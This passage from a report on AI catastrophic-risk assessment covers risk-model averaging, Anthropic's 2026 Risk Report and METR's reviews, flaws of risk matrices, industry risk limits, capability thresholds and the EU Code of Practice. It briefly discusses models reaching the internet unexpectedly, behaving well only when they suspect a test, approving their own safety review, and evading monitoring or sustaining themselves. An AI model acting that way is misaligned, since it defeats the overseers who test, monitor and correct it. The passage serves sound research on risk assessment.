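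The larger search found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. If the search caught only 47% of such cases, it would still have a 5% chance of catching all four (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The search's designers also already knew about those four. And Claude reviewed transcripts from Claude models, so it might overlook the same things they did.

Turning these cases into a likelihood is even harder. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. An assessor of loss of control needs the chance that a model breaks into a real system when a mistake gives it the opportunity, which neither rate quite measures. To estimate that chance, the assessor would have to count only the occasions when a model had that opportunity.

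The cases still show that a model may have internet access when its developer believes it has none. Anyone who assumed that internet restrictions always work should revise that assumption.

### Comparing several models

The workshop participants were close to agreeing that the field needs several risk models instead of one. Different questions may need different models, since a model designed to show whether a risk exceeds a limit may be poor at showing which safeguard would help most. An assessor can also use several models with different assumptions to answer the same question. If the results are similar, the answer depends less on any one assumption, and if they differ, the assessor can look for the assumption responsible.

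Weather forecasters use Bayesian model averaging to combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted better. Suppose one AI risk model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 4%. With equal weights, the average is about 2%. Both models forecast the number of security incidents in the coming year. The first gave the number that occurred a 60% chance, and the second gave it 20%. Their weights become 75% and 25%, and the average falls to 1.1%.

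Averaging the forecasts of several models works well for weather because forecasters can check their predictions every day. Models, like human forecasters, may be accurate on ordinary events but not on catastrophes. Averaging also does little to reduce error if all the models use the same benchmark scores or the same experts, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on priorities may matter more than agreement on the size of a risk. Two risk models might give damage estimates that differ tenfold, yet in both, screening DNA orders prevents more harm than filtering an AI model's answers. A government that can fund only one of these safeguards could then choose between them. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know roughly how large the risk is, which a ranking of safeguards doesn't show.

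The participants broadly agreed that modellers should update a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on a fixed schedule. They also broadly agreed that tests of AI systems should match particular risk scenarios. Many thought that current risk models may give only lower bounds on risk, which makes them poorly suited to showing that a system is safe.

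They did not agree on how often to update the models, how detailed a model should be, or whether AI-simulated experts are good enough to supply its inputs. There is also no agreement on which type of diagram or network suits which risk. They liked the idea of an international panel that compares independently built models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, but worried that governments and companies would press it to understate the danger.

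### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

One developer's assessment shows how an estimate can be reasonable even when the case for it is weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. Anthropic's earlier ratings were slightly lower. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic still rated it as very low in early 2026.

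The August assessment makes eight main claims and gives likelihoods in words for most of them. For example, Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely that they have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. The company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such misalignment.

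Four arguments support the rating of misalignment as "very unlikely". They concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Based on each argument alone, Anthropic rates misalignment "unlikely" for two and "somewhat unlikely" for the other two, so the overall claim is stronger than any of them.

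Several arguments against a risk can justify a low estimate if they are independent. Suppose the odds of severe misalignment start at even and each of four arguments divides them by three. Together, the arguments lower the odds to 1:81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption, they may be worth no more than one argument, which would leave a probability of 25%.

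Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, both the tests of current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones could be misleading. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may find mistakes in the reasoning, but a misaligned model would have a motive to approve the assessment.

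METR's best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

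The reason for a low estimate affects how long it will stay accurate. Suppose one assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe and a 10% chance that it would succeed. Another puts the chance of an attempt at 50% and of success at 0.2%. Both calculate a risk of 0.1%. If later models became capable enough to succeed every time, and nothing else changed, the first assessor's estimate would rise to 1% and the second's to 50%. An assessment that relies on models' limited capabilities therefore needs frequent revision.

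Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the company would report "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low. If the company would also report "low" 60% of the time when the risk was high, a "low" report should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If it would wrongly report "low" only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

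Jurkovic and colleagues called METR's review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's review. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report might therefore have had too much confidence in it.

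The same report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the report's security findings. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Any estimate of pandemic risk that assumed the classifier had worked throughout those months would have needed the same correction.

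METR has judged the risk and the evidence separately in other reviews too. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, although one disagreement slightly reduced METR's confidence in it. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research. The rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had become too good for most of the tests to measure.

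For the August report, Anthropic gave METR much more access to its data on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on a METR investigation, wants developers and outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work.

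Publishing everything could help attackers, and an AI model might learn from a detailed account of gaps in its developer's monitoring. Participants in the 22-expert workshop favoured sharing general findings widely but giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. Other scientists would then have to rely on those bodies' judgement about the details.

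## Combining likelihood and consequence into a level of risk

After estimating a risk's likelihood and consequence and deciding how far to trust those estimates, an assessor has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The assessor usually does this by combining the two estimates into a level of risk and comparing it with the criteria set at the start.

The simplest method is to multiply likelihood by consequence, which gives the expected loss. This single number is easy to add up and compare, but it can make very different risks look the same. An activity that is certain to kill 8,000 people a year and one with a one in a million yearly chance of human extinction both have an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year. An exceedance curve would show the difference, but the assessor needs a likelihood for every size of harm to draw one.

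A risk matrix needs much less information. It is a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. The assessor puts each risk in a cell, and each cell has a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high", often shown in green, yellow or red.

### What is wrong with risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, made four criticisms of this method, and all of them apply to AI catastrophes.

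Matrices have poor resolution. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Suppose the top severity band is "over 1 million deaths" and the bottom likelihood band is "under 1%". A 0.9% chance of killing all 8 billion people then shares a cell with a one in a million chance of killing slightly more than 1 million. The expected loss is 72 million deaths for the first and about one for the second. Cutting the chance of extinction from 0.9% to 0.001% would leave the risk in the same cell, while cutting it from 1.1% to 0.9% would move it down a band.

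Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. For example, a matrix might have two bands on each axis, divided at a likelihood of 50% and a loss of $50 million. It rates a risk as high if both values are in the upper band, low if both are in the lower band, and medium otherwise.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | $45 million | Low | $20 million |
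| B | 60% | $10 million | Medium | $6 million |
| C | 10% | $60 million | Medium | $6 million |

The risk with the lowest rating has more than three times the expected loss of either of the others. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a matrix that similarly reverses the order of two environmental hazards. Such errors are most common when the more likely risks are less severe, and Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than ranking risks at random. The management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is quite common. An AI developer's risk register will probably have it too, with many minor incidents and a few unlikely catastrophes.

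The ratings are a poor guide to spending because they leave out what each control costs and achieves. Suppose a company can spend $10 million either to halve a "high" risk with an expected loss of $40 million or to eliminate two "medium" risks with expected losses of $30 million each. Halving the high risk prevents $20 million of expected losses and eliminating the medium risks prevents $60 million, but a company that always treats high risks first would choose to halve the high risk.

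Finally, people can give very different ratings to the same risk. If a pathogen release has a 90% chance of killing about 100 people and a 10% chance of killing 5 million, one assessor may rate its severity by the most likely outcome and another by the worst plausible one. Neither has made a mistake, because the matrix cannot represent a range of consequences.

### When a matrix is good enough

Cox concluded that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. A matrix can be reasonable when the evidence is coarse. If an assessor can say only that a likelihood is between 0.1% and 10%, writing "1.3%" adds no information, and a matrix with tenfold bands loses very little. The assessor can also shade every cell consistent with the evidence instead of picking one.

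This defence works only if the bands cover the risks being assessed. The matrix below divides the single cell for "under 1%" and "over 1 million deaths" into sixteen cells. Each step up in likelihood or severity raises the level of risk by one.

| Likelihood | 1–10 million deaths | 10–100 million | 100 million–1 billion | Over 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
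| 0.001% to 0.01% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.0001% to 0.001% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Two risks can still be ranked in the wrong order if their levels differ by one. For example, a level 4 risk might have an expected loss of 90,000 deaths and a level 5 risk only 20,000. But if the levels differ by two or more, the higher-level risk always has the larger expected loss. Extinction may need its own column, and so may a permanent loss of control that kills nobody, but an assessor would have to decide how bad each outcome is before assigning levels to its cells.

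Many organisations number their bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers, which makes unlikely catastrophes look too small. A risk in likelihood band 1 and severity band 5 scores 5, while one in likelihood band 2 and severity band 3 scores 6. If each step on both scales means a fivefold increase, the first risk is five times as large as the second. Adding the band numbers, as in the table above, ranks them correctly.

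The labels also affect how people read a matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia et al., 2021) tested several designs on 2,699 people in two online experiments. The designs used the likelihood bands of the British government's risk register, which ran from below 0.2% to above 25% in roughly fivefold steps. People understood the matrix better when its labels also rose fivefold (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5. A matrix was not always better than a short paragraph of text, so an organisation with only two or three catastrophic risks to report could describe them in sentences instead.

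### Limits in other industries

In many industries, regulators set numerical limits on risk. The table gives examples from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, United States | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Nuclear power, United States | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
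| Nuclear power, United States | A large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Transport of dangerous substances, United Kingdom | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
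| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

When a risk falls between the two British nuclear limits, the operator has to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" by adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. According to Behrens and Özcan, the British regulator in practice relies more on this principle than on numbers, and judges each plant separately.

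These limits don't carry over directly to AI, because each is set per unit of activity. If airliners fly 100 million hours a year, a failure at the aviation limit would happen about once in ten years. If people have a billion conversations a day with an AI model, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day.

Limits on the risk to one person also work poorly for catastrophes. Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Each person's risk of dying is 0.1% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which is no higher than Britain's upper limit for a nuclear plant. Yet the expected loss is 800,000 deaths a year. Many regulators therefore have separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, but those limits vary enormously. For 1,000 deaths, the British and Swiss limits in the table differ by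 a factor of 100,000.

If the acceptable likelihood falls in proportion to the number of deaths, Britain's limit of 1 in a million a year for 1,000 deaths becomes an annual limit of about 1 in 8 trillion for extinction (8 billion deaths), and no assessor could show that an AI system meets it.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some instead looked at the risks people already accept, for example when they drive, and a few weighed costs against benefits. The international shipping industry based its limits partly on how much economic benefit, measured by company revenue, aviation produces for each death. That method would work poorly for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than it earns for the company whose model produced it.

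### Proposed limits for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by estimates of risk, by what their models can do, or in other ways.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives illustrative limits for eight kinds of risk. The limit is 1 in 100,000 both for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock caused by automation. The table gives no period for these limits, which matters because a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over a century.

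Current estimates are too imprecise to show that a developer meets such a limit. In the earlier event tree for an AI-assisted pandemic, plausible changes to the four inputs gave estimates from one pandemic in 250,000 years to one in 69 years. A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year lies inside that range, so the event tree cannot show whether the risk is acceptable.

An estimate is sometimes enough to show that a risk is above a limit. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.12%. That is 120 times the proposed limit for loss of control, or about one and a half times if the limit applies to each year separately. Their figure covers every developer and every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, so it does not show that any one model exceeds the limit. But a regulator that adopted this limit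 for the whole industry and accepted the sceptics' estimate would have to conclude that the risk was already too high.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose using limits on risk to set limits on capabilities. A company or, preferably, a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would take the risk above that limit, and the company bases most of its decisions on tests for those capabilities.

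Suppose the limit is an added 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic each year. With the event tree's figures for attacks per year (0.2), release before the police intervene (50%) and a resulting pandemic (10%), the largest acceptable increase in attackers' chance of making the pathogen is:

0.0001 / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point

The company would have to add safeguards once tests suggested that its model gave attackers more help than that. However, the uncertainty in the risk model also affects this limit. With the ranges used earlier for the other three inputs, the largest acceptable increase could be anything from 0.14 to 12.5 percentage points.

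Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore want limits on risk to inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They argue that even imprecise limits make it harder to change the criteria afterwards and, if they share a unit, help a company divide its safety budget between risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

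A limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. One suggested remedy is to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that none of them can easily adjust their answer to bring the total within the limit.

### Why developers use capability thresholds instead

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen unless the model has strong protection against misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted such thresholds by mid-2024.

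The main reason is that developers can test what a model can do far more easily than they can estimate how much harm it will cause. The tests do not require guessing how many terrorists there are, and developers can run them before release, repeat them on each new model and let outsiders check the results.

The level of risk also depends on how often attackers try. Suppose a model would raise any attacker's chance of causing a pandemic by 5 percentage points. If attackers make one serious attempt every 100 years, the model adds a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, compared with 1 in 20 if they make one attempt a year. The model's test results would be the same in both cases, so a capability threshold would trigger the same safeguards.

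The thresholds also leave out society's defences and the severity of the harm. Screening DNA orders can make a model's knowledge less dangerous without changing its test scores. Two capabilities may both cross their thresholds even though one could cause a regional blackout and the other millions of deaths. Jackson and colleagues therefore describe capabilities as sources of risk and point out that capability tests cannot show whether a safeguard is strong enough for the danger it is meant to prevent.

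Capability thresholds can be too strict as well as too lax. In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. A company that did this might restrict a useful model to prevent an attack that nobody had the materials to carry out.

The case for capability thresholds is still strong when nobody can estimate likelihood reliably, especially for loss of control. If a model cannot evade monitoring or keep itself running without human help, a developer may be able to rule out many scenarios without knowing whether the model would try. METR's judgement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low relied mainly on this kind of argument. Once a model can do those things, capability tests no longer show that it is safe, and the developer needs evidence about how it will behave and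 whether its safeguards will hold.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union combines capability thresholds with estimates of risk in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act describes as posing systemic risk. The companies that sign it agree to the following steps:

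1. They write scenarios for each systemic risk and model the risk with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art".
2. They estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a cell in a matrix or a word such as "moderate".
3. They define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may also use estimates of risk to define the tiers.
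4. They decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.
5. They go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the assessment may be wrong, and that the safeguards may fail. The Code gives no formula for setting the margin. For example, if a developer sets its threshold at a score of 60% on a biology test and learns that better prompting can raise a model's score by 15 points, it could add safeguards when a model scores 45%.

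Signatories also have to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Forecasts of catastrophes have no track record, but forecasts of capabilities do. In the 2025 biological risk study, for example, most experts expected AI to match top virologists years later than it did. A developer that relies on similar forecasts should probably have a wide margin.

The Code lets each signatory choose its own tiers and acceptable level of risk, but the signatory must justify these choices to the European Commission's AI Office. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which methods of risk modelling are state of the art, so a company could submit either a detailed simulation or a matrix with a few paragraphs of explanation and argue that it was adequate.

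Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. But the Act's duties are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These duties cover loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

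The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is less clear how the Office will judge the answers. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies still partly define what counts as safe, and that nobody requires them to disclose, as decisions, choices such as when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating what companies choose.

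### Deciding without a credible estimate

Sometimes nobody can produce a credible estimate of the risk. A regulator then needs another way to decide whether a developer may go ahead.

Under the precautionary principle, a regulator can act against a serious danger before scientists have established how large it is. Signatories of the EU's Code recognise this principle, particularly for risks where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment. They agree to consider where current trends in AI development are leading, as well as what existing models can do, when they identify risks.

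The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because every option carries risks. For example, withholding a model that finds software flaws would keep it from criminals, but it could also leave hospitals with flaws that criminals find by other means. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by reserving precaution for irreversible catastrophes, since people can usually still obtain a delayed benefit later but cannot recover from extinction. But some patients may die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped discover, and the principle does not determine how long a delay is justified.

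**Affirmative safety** puts the burden of proof on the developer. Wasil and colleagues propose that a regulator set risk limits and that developers show their risks are below those limits before going ahead, as operators of nuclear plants must. The evidence could cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security and emergency plans. Precaution can justify a restriction, and affirmative safety adds a way for the developer to have it lifted.

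Developers may have no way to meet the standard. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases, a developer would need about 300,000 independent tests without a single failure. The tests would also have to resemble the situations that matter, and the model would have to behave the same way whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. A regulator would therefore have to either stop development or accept weak evidence.

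Supporters could answer that if nobody can show a technology is safe enough, stopping is the right decision. Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree, since they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. The choice depends on who should bear the consequences of ignorance. Developers can at least reduce that ignorance, because they have the models and can pay for research on them.

**Robust decision making**, which researchers at RAND helped develop, is a way to find options that do tolerably well in many possible futures. One version compares options by their "regret", which is how much worse each does than the best option in the same scenario. The table gives invented net benefits, in billions of dollars, for three ways of handling a new model.

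| Option | The model is harmless | Criminals misuse it | Terrorists try to start a pandemic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | −200 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Release to vetted users first | 80 | 20 | −50 | 50 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Releasing the model to vetted users first is the best option in only one scenario, but its largest regret is smaller than any other option's. The developer can choose it without deciding how likely each scenario is.

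The choice depends heavily on which scenarios are in the table. Suppose someone adds a fourth, in which terrorists steal the model from a vetted user and cause $10 trillion of damage. The largest regret of a limited release rises to 10,000, and not releasing the model becomes the best option. Excluding the theft as too unlikely would require a judgement about likelihood, which the method was supposed to avoid.

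A regulator can defend its list of scenarios more easily for the pandemic, because every route shares a few physical steps. Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early would help against many of those routes, and early detection would also help against natural outbreaks. For loss of control, the scenarios missing from the list may matter most, so a regulator has more reason to ask the developer for evidence of safety before allowing the model to act unsupervised.
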